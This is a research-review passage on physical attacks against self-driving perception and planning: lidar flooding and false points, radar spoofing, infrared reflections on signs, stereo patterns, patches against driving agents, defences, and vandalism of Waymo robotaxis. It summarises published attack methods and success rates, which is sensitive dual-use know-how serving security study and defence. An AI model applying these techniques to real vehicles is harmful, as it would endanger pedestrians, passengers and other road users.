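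The AT128 results are harder to interpret. At 50 to 70 metres the attack clearly worked, because the detector found the pedestrian every time without it. Between 20 and 30 metres it had no visible effect, since the detector missed the pedestrian in about half of cases with or without the attack. Within 10 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian less often under attack than without one. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in success to scans in which their device failed to pick up the lidar's light, but the detector's own failures make it hard to measure the attack's effect at these distances. The study's headline success rate of at least 96% up to the braking distance applies only to the Horizon.

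### Which lidars resisted

None of the lidars with pulse fingerprinting fully resisted the attacks. In stationary tests indoors, ordinary flooding removed at most about 20% of the points from the AT128 and another model, the Hesai XT32. The adaptive attack removed 100% of the AT128's points and 96% of the XT32's. Outdoors, it hid a car 12 metres away from a stationary XT32 in 98% of detections over 15 seconds. The Livox Mid-360 has a simpler form of fingerprinting, which ordinary flooding defeated.

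The XT32 was the hardest to attack over a wide area. When the researchers tried to blank out a 60-degree field of view, they removed 38% of the XT32's points and 90% of the AT128's. A narrow attack can hide a pedestrian, but it must be aimed more accurately.

More complicated pulse patterns would be harder to imitate, but they use more pulses. Sending twice as many pulses at the same strength doubles the lidar's laser power, which can endanger people's eyes, while spreading the same power over more pulses reduces its range. This limits how far manufacturers can adapt pulse patterns, which are meant to prevent interference, to defend against attackers.

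Random firing times remain a good defence against false obstacles. For their high-speed injection test, Sato and colleagues used an older lidar, the Velodyne VLP-32c, which scans in a predictable pattern. With the car travelling at 60 km/h, they created a false wall that averaged about 1,000 points when it was 20 to 30 metres ahead. They argue that an automated car would have to brake hard for it, but a human was driving, so the test did not show what an automated car would do.

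### What the self-driving vehicle did

In a separate test, the team attacked a small self-driving development vehicle that carried the older VLP-32c lidar and ran Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. An inflatable dummy the size of an SUV stood in its path. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short. When the team flooded the lidar, the vehicle failed to detect the dummy and drove into it. The team limited the vehicle's speed to 5 km/h to avoid damage.

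The team also projected a false wall in front of the vehicle, this time while it was driving at up to 15 km/h, the highest speed the site allowed. The vehicle stopped and stayed still for as long as the attack continued.

The study therefore has no test in which driving software failed to detect an obstacle at 60 km/h. The researchers consider a crash at that speed very likely, and their aiming results support this for a vehicle that relies on a single lidar. The test vehicle used only lidar to detect objects, whereas robotaxis combine several kinds of sensor, which may or may not help against such attacks. The researchers say that robotaxi companies may have their own defences, and they warned companies with Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles before publication.

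Flooding is also easy to spot in the data. Even if software can't reconstruct the missing pedestrian, it can detect that part of the scene has turned into random points and slow the car down. Sato and colleagues recommend this check, and Suzuki, Sato and colleagues (2025) did further work on detecting the attacks in *From Lab to Road*. Slowing down prevents the worst outcome, but it gives an attacker a way to disrupt traffic.

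### Mirrors, interference and a lost position

An attacker may not need a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) examines the use of flat mirrors to add objects to a lidar's scan or remove them. A mirror deflects the lidar's own pulses, so the lidar registers whatever the mirror reflects as if it were behind the mirror. Fingerprinting the pulses offers no protection, because the echoes are real and carry the correct code.

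*PhantomLiDAR* (2025) uses electromagnetic interference to attack a lidar without going through its optics. The interference can affect the receiving circuit, the sensors that monitor the lidar's condition, or the parts that steer its beam, even though manufacturers test lidars for electromagnetic compatibility.

False points can also corrupt a car's estimate of its own position. Many automated vehicles estimate how they have moved by lining up successive lidar scans. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) adds points that change over time to pull this alignment off course. Older versions of the attack often failed in cities and indoors, where many real walls and corners keep the alignment correct, but the new one is much more successful there. The team's defence compares the lidar's estimate of movement with one from the vehicle's motion sensors, which a laser can't affect.

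### Radar

Most car radars send out a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is already sending at a higher frequency, and the difference between the two gives the distance. If the frequency rises by $S$ hertz per second and the difference is $f_b$, then

$$d = \frac{c f_b}{2S}.$$

As with lidar, a copy of the radar's signal that arrives 100 nanoseconds late makes an object appear 15 metres too far away. But the frequency of the attacker's signal has to rise at the same rate as the radar's, or the false echo won't form a clear object. To be convincing, the false object also needs a plausible speed, because the radar measures speed from small changes between successive echoes.

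MadRadar, an attack that University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) describes in a short summary, works without advance knowledge of these settings. It picks up the target radar's signal, estimates the radar's settings in real time and generates a matching signal. Its developers built a prototype on programmable radio equipment and tested it in physical case studies, where it could add, remove or move objects in the radar's output. So radar is open to the same kinds of false detection as lidar. The summary gives no distances, vehicle speeds or success rates, and it does not describe how a car responds to the altered detections.

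### Infrared light on signs

Attackers can use light against cameras too. Cameras without an infrared filter record infrared light, which people can't see. In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) used an infrared laser to put reflections on traffic signs that these cameras recorded but people couldn't see. They tested two major types of sign-recognition model with four infrared-sensitive cameras. The attack succeeded in up to 100% of cases indoors with everything stationary, and in at least 80.5% outdoors with a moving vehicle.

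A defence meant to guarantee correct results wrongly certified at least 33.5% of attacked cases as safe. The study's own method, which looks for the physical characteristics of reflected laser light, detected 96% of attacks. A filter on the camera would address the cause by blocking that light.

These success rates are for recognition models and cameras, not for cars on sale. A car that stores one correct reading may withstand an attack that succeeds in most frames, as the rooftop tests of sign stickers showed.

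Thermal cameras, which detect heat instead of reflected light, can also be tricked. The heise online article *Study: How thermal cameras in autonomous vehicles can be tricked* reports that University of Florida researchers used other heat sources to make the cameras show phantom obstacles, without touching the cameras.

### Stripes that change the distance

Some vehicles measure distance with two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears at noticeably different positions in the two pictures, while a distant one hardly shifts. If the cameras are a distance $B$ apart, have a focal length of $f$ pixels and see the object shifted by $u$ pixels, its distance is

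$$Z = \frac{fB}{u}.$$

To find $u$, the software has to match each point in the left picture with the same point in the right one. A repeating pattern makes this ambiguous, because every stripe looks like the next. If the pattern repeats every $r$ pixels, the shifts $u$, $u+r$ and $u-r$ all match about equally well. With cameras 0.3 metres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 15 metres ahead shifts by 20 pixels. If a pattern on its back repeats every 5 pixels, the software could also find a shift of 25 pixels, which puts the car at 12 metres, or 15 pixels, which puts it at 20 metres.

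Researchers have tested this with a real vehicle, according to University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, and an automated vehicle's perception system placed part of that car closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The same weakness appeared in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and a small pattern in the right place could be enough. The report gives no speeds, distances or success rates.

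A repeated pattern alone does not always produce a false distance. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a patch with a plain repeated pattern placed 7 metres away was estimated to be at 7.1 metres, so the researchers had to optimise the pattern. Results may depend on the matching software as well as on the pattern and its position. True distances are also hard to establish outdoors. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes tests with a ground robot whose cameras sat at the height of an SUV. The robot had no lidar, so the researchers had to infer the true distances from the pictures.

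Sara Rampazzi, who led the Florida research, says such errors "can also happen naturally", for example at a fence with regular bars. Her team therefore changed how the software handles repeated patterns, instead of just training it on more examples. Such a fix should help in ordinary traffic as well as against an attacker.

### Tape on the sensor

An attacker who can reach the car doesn't have to aim a signal at its sensors. In August 2026, Calipari and colleagues, a team from Munich, presented what they call a perspective-shift attack, in which someone sticks a special tape over a lidar or a camera. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, notes that both sensors are accessible from outside and that few owners check them for tape. His short account includes no measurements, but even a small optical error would matter. If a covering bent incoming light by one degree,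 an object 50 metres away would appear almost 0.9 metres to the side of its true position.

An attacker needs only a moment with a parked car to apply tape, which then stays on the car at any speed. The tape also remains as evidence, and a company that inspects its sensors regularly may find it.

The table lists the most demanding demonstration of each attack. The lidar figures come from Sato and colleagues, and "research vehicle" means their Autoware.ai test vehicle.

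| Sensor | Attack | Equipment and access | Greatest distance and speed | Effect | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older lidar | False points timed to its scan | Tracking laser at the roadside; predictable scan pattern | Human-driven car at 60 km/h, with the false wall up to 60 m ahead | False wall; research vehicle stopped from up to 15 km/h | Commercial lidar and research vehicle |
| Lidar without pulse fingerprinting | Flooding | Tracking laser at the roadside | Human-driven car at 60 km/h, starting at 110 m | Pedestrian hidden; research vehicle hit a dummy at up to 5 km/h | Commercial lidars and research vehicle |
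| Lidar with pulse fingerprinting | Adaptive flooding | Tracking laser at the roadside; rough knowledge of the scan | Human-driven car at 60 km/h, starting at 110 m | Pedestrian hidden at 40–70 m, unclear effect at 20–30 m | Commercial lidar with a public detector |
| Radar | Matching false radio signal | Programmable radio; no prior knowledge of settings | Physical case studies with a real-time prototype | Objects added, removed or moved | Component |
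| Camera without infrared filter | Infrared reflections on a sign | Laser with a clear line to the sign | Outdoor tests from a moving vehicle | Sign misread in at least 80.5% of cases | Cameras and recognition models |
| Pair of cameras | Repeating pattern | Projector or printed pattern on an object ahead | Test with a real vehicle at a closed site | Part of a car appeared closer, enough to trigger braking | Automated test vehicle |
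| Lidar or camera | Tape | Brief contact with the sensor | Attached to the sensor | Shifted perspective | Sensors |

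## When perception is fooled, does the car crash?

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested stickers that made a detector miss a stop sign 71% of the time. A simulated car using this detector still stopped on every run. When the team redesigned such stickers to account for the rest of the car, simulated cars failed to stop in about 70% of runs on average.

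For safety, what matters is the conditional crash probability $q$, the probability that a car crashes, given that it has met an attack. If the attack hides an obstacle, several things have to go wrong in turn:

$$q = P(\text{missed}) \times P(\text{not recovered} \mid \text{missed}) \times P(\text{unsafe plan} \mid \text{not recovered}) \times P(\text{collision} \mid \text{unsafe plan}).$$

Most attack research measures only the first factor. The other factors can only lower $q$, but by how much depends on the attack, because each is conditional on the ones before it. So multiplying factors from different studies would not give a meaningful $q$.

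### One missed pedestrian

Suppose a car drives at 35 miles per hour towards a pedestrian whose clothes carry a pattern that hides them from the camera's detector. At speed $v$ and deceleration $b$, the car needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

to stop. With hard braking at 6 m/s², that is about 20 metres. If the detector would normally find the pedestrian at 45 metres, the attack has to work over 25 metres of road, or 1.6 seconds.

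Tracking may correct the error first. A tracker typically adds an object to the car's list after a few detections in a row, and deletes it only after a set number of misses in a row. If the detector misses the pedestrian with probability $m$ in each frame, independently of the other frames, the probability of $R$ misses in a row is $m^R$. Autoware.ai, the driving system from the lidar tests, deletes an object after 5 misses, while a setting from the research literature allows 40. An attack that works in 90% of frames has a 59% chance of causing 5 misses in a row, but only a 1.5% chance of causing 40. At 20 frames per second, 40 misses take two seconds, and the car covers 31 metres in that time. A car that was already tracking the pedestrian at 45 metres would still have them on its list at 14 metres, and should have begun to brake well before that. To defeat such a tracker, the attack has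 to keep the pedestrian off the list from the start. (Some production cars remember signs for even longer, as the rooftop tests showed.)

The car's other sensors can also detect an object that the camera misses. A printed pattern doesn't change the shape of a body, so a lidar should still detect the pedestrian. Whether the car then brakes depends on whether its software accepts a detection that the camera doesn't confirm.

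A map can't help with a pedestrian, because it only contains things that stay in place. It could help with a hidden stop sign by showing where to stop. But a car that always relied on its map over its camera would ignore a temporary road-closure sign.

The planner works from the list of objects, so if a pedestrian isn't on it, the planned path may run straight through them. The car may still be driving slowly for another reason, such as a crossing on the map or a braking car ahead. Otherwise, the error carries over into the plan, which the controller follows accurately.

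Emergency braking is the last defence inside the car. If a car is travelling at 35 miles per hour and a separate system detects the pedestrian at 12 metres and brakes immediately at 8 m/s², the car hits them at about 16 miles per hour. If the system detects them at 5 metres, the car hits them at about 29. To provide this protection, the emergency system also needs its own way of detecting obstacles. The lane departure warning in the OpenPilot tests was not independent in this way, and it stayed silent.

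### A sign that the detector missed and the car obeyed

Wang and Luo's team studied the steps from camera to brakes in a system without lidar, a map or emergency braking. They printed full-size stop signs with stickers from three published attacks and filmed them on a real road from between 45 and 4 metres away. For each of nine distance ranges, they calculated how often a detector found the sign. They then simulated a car approaching a stop sign and randomly deleted detections to match those rates. The car had a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot.

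The team tested five pairings of attack and detector at 25 to 35 miles per hour, with ten runs at each speed. No attack caused a violation at any speed where the car stopped properly for an unaltered sign. At 30 miles per hour, for example, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Under the SIB attack, the detector YOLO v3 still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, so the car had already registered the sign by the time it had to brake.

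The 71% also overstates the attack's effect. It is the average miss rate over all nine distance ranges for RP2 on an older detector, YOLO v2, which never detected even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. The same average for the unaltered sign is 66%, so the stickers added only about five percentage points. The other pairings did show a gap between fooling the detector and fooling the car, but in this one the attack hardly fooled the detector.

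Zero violations in ten runs is also weak evidence of safety, since it is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 26%. The simulation also made tracking easier by deleting detections independently of one another. On a road, misses tend to come in long streaks, which cause a tracker to drop an object.

Wang and colleagues then made two changes to the way they designed the stickers. The first concerned the size of the sign in the picture. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s = fL/D$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. A car at constant speed $v$ with a camera that takes $\eta$ pictures per second therefore records

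$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta L f}{v s^2}$$

frames per pixel of width. It sees the sign at small sizes in far more frames than at large ones, whereas earlier designs had given all sizes equal weight. The second change was to ignore distances at which success has no effect. Once the car is too close to stop, it no longer matters whether the detector finds the sign, and at very long range the detector wouldn't find it anyway.

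The table shows the share of simulated runs in which the car ran the stop sign after both changes. With the original stickers, the share was 0% in every case. A dash marks speeds that the team left out because the car did not reliably stop even for an unaltered sign.

| Attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 100% | – | – |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | – |
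| FTE on YOLO v5 | 10% (after a further adjustment) | 80% | 100% |

The average miss rate over all distances rose only from about 55% to 74%, but the violation rate rose from zero to 72%. The attack worked better at higher speeds because a faster car has to detect the sign from further away to brake in time, and at that distance the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide.

The tracker protected the car less well when the hidden object was a pedestrian. The team digitally added a published T-shirt pattern to videos of real people. Even the original pattern led to simulated collisions in 47% of runs, and the redesigned one in 82%. Without the YOLO v2 detector, the rates were 33% and 82%. The finding that published attacks have no effect on the car therefore applies to these stop-sign stickers but not to every object.

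### Agents that learn to drive

The simulated car in that study had separate software for detection, tracking and planning. Many newer research systems use one network that takes in camera images, sometimes with lidar data, and returns a planned path or steering commands. These end-to-end agents have no list of objects that a tracker could correct. Researchers usually test them in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator in which the agent's actions determine its next sensor inputs.

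Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested three agents from CARLA's public competition, TCP, NEAT and Rails, without changing their code. The attacker knew the network's parameters but not the rest of the agent. The researchers placed patches on a simulated street, some computed to stop the car and others to steer it off its path. The stopping patches worked on all three agents, while a patch of random noise had no effect on TCP.

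The steering patches failed. TCP's network planned a left turn into the oncoming lane, but the car drove straight. TCP and NEAT both compare the planned direction with the direction of the next GPS point on their route, and steer towards the GPS point if the two directions differ too much. When the researchers switched off this rule in TCP, the same patch made the car leave its lane. The patch failed against NEAT even without the rule, probably because of the controller that converts the planned path into steering. Wong and colleagues calculate that TCP's rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

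The rule checks where the car is going but has no information about whether the car should stop, which may explain why it did not block the stopping patches. The rule was meant to correct ordinary driving errors, so its protection against attacks is accidental.

Another attack, JackZebra (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Crash*), did steer TCP. It uses a car with a screen on its rear that drives in front of the victim. A camera tracks how the victim responds, and the screen switches between patterns that pull it left, pull it right or keep it straight. The attacker aims to lead the victim to a chosen place without a crash. In CARLA, the attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes against TCP and on as many against SimLingo, an agent that includes a language model. Success fell from 25 of 26 attempts on routes with one intersection to 20 of 26 on routes with three.

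Wong's team attacked TCP with a patch fixed to one spot, while JackZebra used a screen that stayed in view and corrected the attack when it failed. The two teams also used different versions of TCP, so it is unclear which difference decided the outcome. Sun and colleagues attribute the failures to simulator crashes, traffic lights, other traffic and narrow roads. Their main results don't include runs with the same lead car and a blank screen, which would show how often the victim would follow that car anyway.

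Both of these studies attacked agents that rely only on cameras. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked only the camera images of two agents that also use lidar, Transfuser and Interfuser. They simulated the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's image stabiliser, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and small pixel changes that make a detector report objects that aren't there. CARLA's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, for example 0.6 for a collision with another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

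| Agent | Simulated attack | No attack | Every frame | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | Blur | 100 | 0.1 | 18 | 36 |
| Transfuser | Strong interference | 100 | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 |
| Transfuser | Ghost objects, larger changes | 100 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60 |
| Interfuser | Blur | 74.2 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70 |
| Interfuser | Strong interference | 74.2 | 60 | 12.6 | 100 |
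| Interfuser | Ghost objects, larger changes | 74.2 | 50 | 35 | 42 |

The study's headline figure, a drop of up to 99%, covers both dangerous driving and a car that barely moves. Under constant blur, Transfuser drove 65% of the route and incurred penalties equivalent to about a dozen collisions with other vehicles, which would be a disaster on a real street. Under constant strong interference, it covered about three metres, or 0.26% of the route, without committing any offence, which would amount to a breakdown.

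The results come from a single route of 1,130 metres, and many of them follow no clear pattern. Transfuser had a perfect score with strong interference in every fourth frame, but not with interference in every eleventh. Interfuser sometimes did better under attack, because when not attacked it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. One chance encounter with another car can change a score by 40%, so only the largest effects, such as that of constant blur, are convincing.

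The planning stage can also turn a small error into a large one. Some planners use a network to score a fixed set of possible paths, then choose the one with the highest score. If a safe path scores only slightly above a dangerous one, a small change in the picture can reverse their order. In *Off the Rails* (2026), Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues tested four such planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded traffic scenes. They digitally pasted a computed patch onto other vehicles in the pictures, covering half of each vehicle's outline. The share of scenes with an at-fault collision rose from 1.3% to 13.6% for the planner DiffusionDrive, but only from 9.3% to 10.7% for GTRS-DP. For the other two, it rose from 2.6% to 9.1% and from 0.7% to 2.9%.

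The team also reports a 100% attack success rate on a single recorded drive. That figure provides little evidence about safety, since a patch of random colours also scored 100% on one of the planners without increasing collisions. NAVSIM evaluates the planned path against recorded traffic and gives the planner no new images as the car moves, so it isn't a closed-loop test. A real car would plan again a moment later and might correct the mistake. Bouzidi and colleagues also chose planners with no separate safety check after the scoring, and they recommend adding one.

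### How much of this happened on real hardware?

JackZebra is the only one of these closed-loop simulation studies to include a moving physical car, which was a toy-sized kit. The kit car was programmed to go straight and drove indoors behind a second model car that had a phone as its screen. The pattern for a left turn changed the kit car's steering by an average of about 20 degrees. This shows that the patterns work through a real camera, but the test did not include leading the car along a route through traffic.

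In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a full-size Audi Q8 with lidar and six cameras. They digitally altered the 97 numbers that describe the car and its surroundings to the planner. This moved the endpoint of the planned path by up to about eight metres, but the planner's output never controlled the car. Each number could change by up to 0.05, whatever it stood for. That is five centimetres for a position, but for lane curvature, if it is measured per metre as usual, it would turn a straight road into a bend with a 20-metre radius. A sticker or laser might not be able to produce such a combination of changes.

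| Study | What drove | Did its decisions move a car? | Physical part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Camera-based system with tracker and planner | In simulation | Full-size printed signs, filmed with a phone |
| Wong and colleagues | TCP, NEAT and Rails | In simulation | None |
| Sahu and colleagues | Transfuser and Interfuser | In simulation | None |
| Sun and colleagues | TCP and SimLingo | In simulation; TCP also indoors | Toy-sized cars and a phone screen |
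| Bouzidi and colleagues | Four planners on recorded scenes | No | None |
| Mohan and colleagues | Three path-planning networks | No | Full-size car, with the attack in software |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Steering network | Yes | Small cars at 1–2 m/s and a projector |

The vehicle that hit an inflatable dummy in the lidar tests came closer to a real crash, though only at walking pace.

### Combining sensors

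The case for a second sensor rests on the assumption that an attack on one leaves the other working. Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian from the camera with probability $p_c$ and from the lidar with probability $p_l$, independently. If the car brakes when either sensor reports someone, the attack succeeds with probability

$$P_{\text{either}} = p_c\,p_l .$$

If the car brakes only when both agree, the attack succeeds with probability

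$$P_{\text{both}} = 1-(1-p_c)(1-p_l).$$

With $p_c = 0.9$ and $p_l = 0.05$, the attack succeeds 4.5% of the time under the first rule and 90.5% under the second. For an attack that creates a false pedestrian, the figures swap, because the first rule makes the car brake for anything that either sensor reports. A designer can weigh detections by distance or confidence, but using this to make objects harder to hide from the car tends to make it easier to trick the car into braking for false ones.

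Learned fusion follows neither rule. Training determines how much the network relies on each sensor, and the training data may not have included a badly blurred picture alongside a perfect lidar scan. Transfuser's collapse under constant blur shows that an intact lidar doesn't guarantee safe driving.

Attackers can also target both sensors at once. Sun and colleagues summarise earlier work in which physical changes caused matching errors in camera and lidar data, and in which attackers shaped false lidar points to agree with the camera image. The second method is possible because a single camera measures an object's direction much more reliably than its distance, so false points in the right direction can seem to match the image even at the wrong distance. Either way, the errors are no longer independent, and the 4.5% no longer applies. Adding a third sensor such as radar makes the attack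 harder, but the calculation still assumes independent errors.

### Checks for consistency

A car can also check its perception against information it already has. Tracking compares new detections with earlier ones, and TCP's GPS rule compares perception with the planned route. A route check should be particularly useful against JackZebra, since a car that has turned the wrong way can still determine and report its position. But robotaxis also leave their planned route for ordinary reasons, such as a blocked street, so a deviation alone doesn't prove an attack.

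Other checks look for contradictions between pictures. The detector that Sahu and colleagues propose compares pictures from three cameras with overlapping views, and compares each set of pictures with the one before. This makes sense for blur or interference, which can affect cameras differently and change from one moment to the next. But a sticker on a sign is a real object that appears in the right place in every camera and every frame, so there are far fewer contradictions to find.

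In the team's tests, the detector classified all 4,450 samples correctly. These came from a different simulated route from the training data but contained the same three attacks. The detector raised no false alarms on the 1,780 normal samples, but by the rule of three, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 0.17% per sample. At 20 samples per second, that would be about 120 false alarms an hour. If the car stops at every alarm, an attacker can again use this to disrupt traffic.

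### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Stop-sign stickers that didn't account for tracking had a 0% violation rate against a simulated car that used tracking as a defence. When Wang and Luo's team took tracking into account, the rate for the same car rose to 72%. Tests with existing attacks measure how well a defence handles patterns designed without it in mind, but attackers can design for a defence once it is in use.

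For an attack detector, this requires only one more term in the attacker's search. Let $L_{\text{drive}}$ be small when the car does what the attacker wants, and $L_{\text{alarm}}$ be small when the detector stays silent. The attacker then looks for the pattern $\delta$ that minimises

$$L_{\text{drive}}(\delta) + \mu\,L_{\text{alarm}}(\delta),$$

where $\mu$ sets the importance of avoiding the alarm. If the detector is a neural network, the attacker can run the search with the same methods as before. Carlini and Wagner had bypassed ten published detection methods by 2017, in work that Sahu and colleagues cite. Sahu's team did not test its own detector in this way. They argue that an adapted attack would need sound waves or radio interference of a precision that is hard to achieve outdoors. That is plausible for those two attacks, but not for the ghost objects, where the attacker already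 controls individual pixels.

Attacks sometimes get past a defence they were not designed to beat. Sun and colleagues tested a filter that smooths parts of the picture with unusually sharp contrasts, without redesigning their patterns for it. Successful hijackings fell from 13 of 14 to 9 of 14. In four of the five failures, the victim still drove 98% to 99% of the attacker's route and missed only the end. The drop in successful hijackings therefore overstates the filter's protection, because in those four cases it would not have kept a passenger away from the attacker's destination.

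### Defences with a proof

A certified defence replaces the search for attacks with a mathematical guarantee. One design divides a picture into overlapping vertical bands, has a network classify each band separately, and takes a vote. Suppose that the picture is $W$ columns wide and that a band of $b$ columns starts at every column, continuing at the left edge when it runs off the right. A patch that is $m$ columns wide can touch at most $m+b-1$ bands. At worst, the attacker moves all those votes from the winning answer to the runner-up. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the answer can't change as long as

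$$n_1 - n_2 > 2(m+b-1).$$

This holds for every patch pattern and position, even if the attacker knows the defence completely. For an image 224 columns wide, with bands of 20 columns and a patch 22 columns wide, the winning class must lead by more than 82 votes.

The guarantee depends on the assumed size of the patch. In a picture of the whole scene, a poster doubles in width each time the car halves its distance to it. For a patch 44 columns wide, the lead must exceed 126 of the 224 votes, and at 93 columns or more, no lead is large enough. The guarantee can therefore be lost as the car approaches.

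The guarantee also covers only what the proof describes, which here is the label of one picture with one patch. It does not cover a projection across the road, a false lidar echo or a braking decision. A guarantee that the answer won't change is also useless if the answer was wrong to begin with. Each band shows only a narrow strip of the scene, so the vote may well be less accurate on ordinary pictures than a network that uses the whole picture. Other designs can certify other tasks, but each needs a stated limit on what the attacker may change, and people on a public street don't have to stay within it.

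### What is known about $q$

None of these studies measured $q$ for a current robotaxi. They didn't test a complete vehicle, with its own cameras, lidars, radars, map and emergency braking, at road speed against an attack designed for that combination. A developer may have done so privately, but can't use unpublished results to support a public claim.

The results for other systems can't supply the missing estimate of $q$. If a simulated car runs a stop sign 72% of the time, its $q$ is below 72%, because a crash also requires someone to be in the way. A planner that chooses a colliding path on NAVSIM might correct itself a moment later. The lidar vehicle that hit the dummy shows that $q$ is above zero for a slow vehicle with one kind of sensor, but that doesn't establish a minimum for a car with three kinds.

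There is no single $q$ either, because it depends on the attack, the place and the attacker's knowledge. It is probably low for someone who copies a published sticker, since such stickers mostly failed on production cars and a robotaxi has more ways to detect the error. No published evidence supports a low figure for an attacker who knows the vehicle's software and designs the attack for all of it. Every redesign in this section that took more of the car into account made the attack stronger, and nobody has shown where those gains stop for a robotaxi.

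Attacks that make a car stop need a separate $q$. They worked on all three CARLA agents in Wong's study, and more cautious software tends to make them easier. The likely crash is a rear-end collision, which none of the closed-loop tests counted.

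## How often do people deliberately interfere with automated cars, and do crash statistics count it?

Between September and late November 2026, one man in Denver reportedly used a Toyota Corolla and traffic cones to trap Waymo cars and threw eggs at them, about 30 times in all. Crash statistics leave out nearly all crude interference like this, which makes up most of the public evidence on the attack encounter rate $a$, the number of attacks a car meets per mile.

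### Cones, eggs and slashed tyres

The first well-known campaign was in San Francisco in the summer of 2023, when activists who opposed robotaxis spread videos showing that placing a traffic cone on a driverless car's bonnet made it stop and stay stopped. Later incidents had less to do with protest. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo bullying is suddenly a trend. Can the company stop it?* describes people who blocked Waymos to harass the passengers or spray-painted the windows while passengers were inside. It also reports that Waymo filed two lawsuits in July 2024, accusing a San Francisco resident in one of slashing tyres on 19 cars in three days, and an Oakland man in the other of deliberately hitting a Waymo twice with his Tesla.

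In August 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged a man over attacks on several Waymos. According to the complaint, summarised in CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco*, he put a cone on one car's sensors, damaged another's tyres, and caved in the windscreen of a third by stamping on it while a passenger was inside. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* cites New York Times reporting that people in other American cities have thrown rocks at Waymos, set them on fire or tried to run them off the road.

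The Denver case is unusual because someone counted the incidents. The man typically stopped his Corolla in front of a Waymo and put cones around the Waymo so that it couldn't move. He then threw eggs at it, sometimes without leaving his seat. At least one of the Waymos had a passenger, who filmed the attack and said he felt safe inside. The police had pictures of the man and traced the Corolla to a company that leases cars to Lyft drivers. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* suggests that he was angry about losing business to robotaxis, but nobody has confirmed a motive.

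Prosecutors at first saw no crime because the eggs had done no damage. Waymo disagreed, saying it had to take the cars out of service and pay for cleaning, at a cost of roughly $2,000. The district attorney's office then began collecting evidence of damage. In early December it was still unclear whether anyone would face charges, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*.

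None of these incidents involved an altered sign, a road patch or a false sensor signal. Such an attack could still have happened on a public road without anyone recognising it, and the crash records described below have no field for recording one.

### Why a ring of cones works

A ring of cones isn't quite a physical attack on perception, because the cones are real and the car detects them correctly. The attacker exploits the car's driving behaviour, which includes not pushing through cones. Since every robotaxi is supposed to be careful around roadworks, the attacker needs no knowledge of its model, and a better detector only makes the attack more reliable. (A cone placed over the sensors comes closer, since it also blocks their view.)

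Making cars less likely to stop for cones would be dangerous. In 2026, Waymos drove between cones into active construction zones on freeways. But a car that treats every cone as a barrier is easier to trap. As with written orders on signs, the car has to judge whether someone with authority put the cones there. Waymo's cars can ask a human agent for more information about an unusual scene, so a person could recognise a fake roadblock. However, the agent can't pick up the cones, as a human driver could, and in Denver a Corolla often blocked the way as well.

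### A rough encounter rate

A Waymo spokesperson told The San Francisco Standard that such events were "exceedingly rare" among hundreds of thousands of monthly trips, but didn't give a number. If one in 10,000 trips involved such an event, 300,000 trips a month would mean 30 incidents a month.

For Denver, one can at least estimate the order of magnitude. Waymo's whole fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, according to Stumpf. If it has about 4,000 cars, slightly more than the 3,871 in the June recall, each one averages about 1,000 miles a week. Just over 100 of them operate in Denver. Over about ten weeks, the encounter rate there was therefore roughly

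$$a_{\text{Denver}} \approx \frac{30}{100 \times 1{,}000 \times 10} = 30 \text{ per million miles}.$$

That is about 45 times the rate at which Waymo's cars are involved in injury crashes, which is 0.67 per million miles. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because the number of cars in Denver may have changed over those weeks and those cars may drive more or less than average. It also includes only one man's attacks. Dividing the same 30 incidents by the roughly 40 million miles that the whole fleet drove in that time gives 0.75 per million miles, far below the Denver rate.

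The rate of deliberate interference depends on the decisions of very few people, unlike the rate of ordinary crashes. It may fall almost to zero if the man in Denver stops, or rise tenfold if ten others copy him. In San Francisco, Waymo alleges in a lawsuit that one person slashed the tyres of 19 cars in three days. Even a long record from before such a person starts is of little use for predicting the rate in the weeks that follow.

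Official records would also have missed most of the Denver incidents. Waymo's investigators told the police of about 30 but sought charges in only seven, or 23%. For subtler attacks the undercount could be far worse. Let $d$ be the share of attacks that somebody recognises as attacks. Over $N$ miles, the expected number on record is then

$$E = a N d .$$

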